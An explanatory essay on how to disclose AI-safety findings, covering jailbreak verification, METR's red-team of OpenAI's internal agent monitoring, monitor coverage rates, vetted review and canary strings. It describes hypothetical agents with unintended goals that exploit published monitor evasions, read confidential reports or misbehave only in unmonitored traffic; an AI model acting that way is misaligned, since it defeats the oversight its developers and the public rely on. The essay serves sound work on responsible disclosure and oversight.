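Some claims are easy to check once the details are published. According to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, anyone can run the code for a full attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the keys. A subtler result, such as the one on AES, may need a computer-checkable proof, and experts must still confirm that the proof states the right theorem.

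A finder can let others partly verify a jailbreak without revealing it. An independent expert could write new test questions for the finder to run, then judge the answers without seeing the prompt. The finder could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but lets anyone confirm later what the finder knew on that date. Neither method shows how much harm the jailbreak could do, but either would be better than an unsupported claim.

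The companies are also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography. A jailbreak of those safeguards could therefore let someone rediscover the secret, if the model is capable enough. Anyone who found such a jailbreak would have an unusually good reason to report it privately, even if it produced nothing dangerous in their own tests.

### When the reader is a model

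A monitor evasion, in which an AI agent does something its monitor should flag but doesn't, might help people who misuse the model. It might also help the agent itself, if the agent has picked up a goal that its developer didn't intend. Such an agent could find a published evasion while browsing, or later models could learn of it from their training data.

A private report isn't automatically safe either. AI companies use agents on their own code and documents, so an agent might be able to open a confidential report. Companies should keep such reports where their agents can't read them, a precaution that ordinary embargoes don't require.

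There seems to be no documented case of a model learning an evasion from a publication and then using it. The danger is still plausible for a model that can follow a description but couldn't have worked out the evasion by itself. It is smaller for a very capable model, which may find the weakness anyway, and for a model that isn't inclined to avoid oversight.

Publishing the details also does little to speed up repairs, because usually only the company that runs the monitor can make them. Whoever finds the flaw can tell that company privately, along with any other developers who may have similar monitors.

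But the public has a stronger interest in the result than it does for most jailbreaks, because outsiders can't test a monitor that runs inside a company the way anyone can try a jailbreak on a chatbot. If the company and its evaluators say nothing, legislators and customers have to take the company's word that the monitoring works.

### What METR and OpenAI disclosed

The most informative example so far is a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff.

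The testers' detailed findings went into a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR published an account on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. The public learned that the testers had found several new vulnerabilities, and roughly what kind. It also learned that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents was eligible for monitoring when they ran on GPT-5.5 or a model of similar or greater power, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

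OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim. The exercise covered the system as it stood on 21 July, so the figures were three months old when they appeared. Their age made them less useful both for exploiting the system and for judging how well it worked in October.

A week later, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the current system, which has four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI also reported that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It was not monitoring such runs when the METR exercise began. The change is substantial, but we can't tell how much of it the testers prompted, because other changes were already under way.

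OpenAI had also set out how it will disclose its own models' misbehaviour in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September with six reports on unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Such disclosure is useful for learning what models do, but it is voluntary and can't include behaviour the company never detected, so it doesn't replace outside tests of the monitor.

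### Publishing the rate without the method

A coverage figure like 75% to 94% helps the public judge the monitoring while giving an agent very little it could use. But a monitor's performance also depends on how much bad behaviour it catches in the traffic it covers. If it flags 90% of that behaviour, and bad behaviour is spread evenly across all traffic, it catches between 68% and 85% of the total. An agent that could choose to misbehave only in unmonitored traffic would be caught much less often than these averages suggest, so a company should also report how the monitor performs against deliberate attempts to avoid it.

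A rate published without its method is also easy to inflate. A company that tests its monitor on crude evasions will get a high score, and readers who can't see the tests won't know why. The figure means more if an outsider chose the tests, as in the METR exercise, and if the company commits beforehand to publishing the result. Even then, we don't know whether publishing the figure makes a company improve its monitor. OpenAI already had the full private report when METR's account came out, so its repairs don't show whether publication had an effect.

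### Sharing the details with a few people

Vetted access means showing the details to selected experts who agree to keep them confidential. The METR exercise is decent evidence that this can find problems, because two outsiders found new weaknesses in three weeks. But it was a pilot at one company, and it doesn't show how often vetted experts leak details or miss flaws.

The terms of access affect how much readers can trust the published result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) sets out its terms unusually clearly at the start. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. METR states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal report, and they expect different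 terms in future.

Every evaluator should publish a statement like this so that readers know whether anything is missing. If a company vetoes an entire review, however, readers never see the statement either. Announcing each review before it starts would solve that problem with little effort.

It also matters who chooses the experts. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic chose Katie Moussouris to read Amazon's report, and her opinion would probably have persuaded more people if somebody else had picked her. Cryptographers now have a standing group that could help, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It will advise researchers on how to disclose an advance and reach the people it affects, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). Its members are publicly named, so readers can look for conflicts of interest. The group soon published an assessment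 of Anthropic's lattice research, but that research was already public, so the assessment is weaker evidence that such a group could handle a secret.

### Keeping text out of training data

An author can mark a document, usually with a unique string of characters called a canary string, so that developers can find the document and remove it from their training data. Creators of AI benchmarks have done this for years to stop models from memorising the answers.

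The method works only if every developer chooses to filter and does it properly. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a benchmark that carries such a marker, accidentally got into the training data. The marker is also lost when somebody paraphrases or translates the text, or copies only the interesting paragraph. If ten unmarked summaries of an evasion circulate, and a developer's other filters have an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that all ten stay out of the training data is only about 35%.

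Markers don't stop an agent from reading the page while browsing. They might help an agent find such documents, because every marked page contains the same string. A developer can block only its own agents from particular sites, not another company's.

Adding a marker to a public account of a monitor's weaknesses takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing. But markers are far too unreliable to justify publishing a working evasion that would otherwise stay private.
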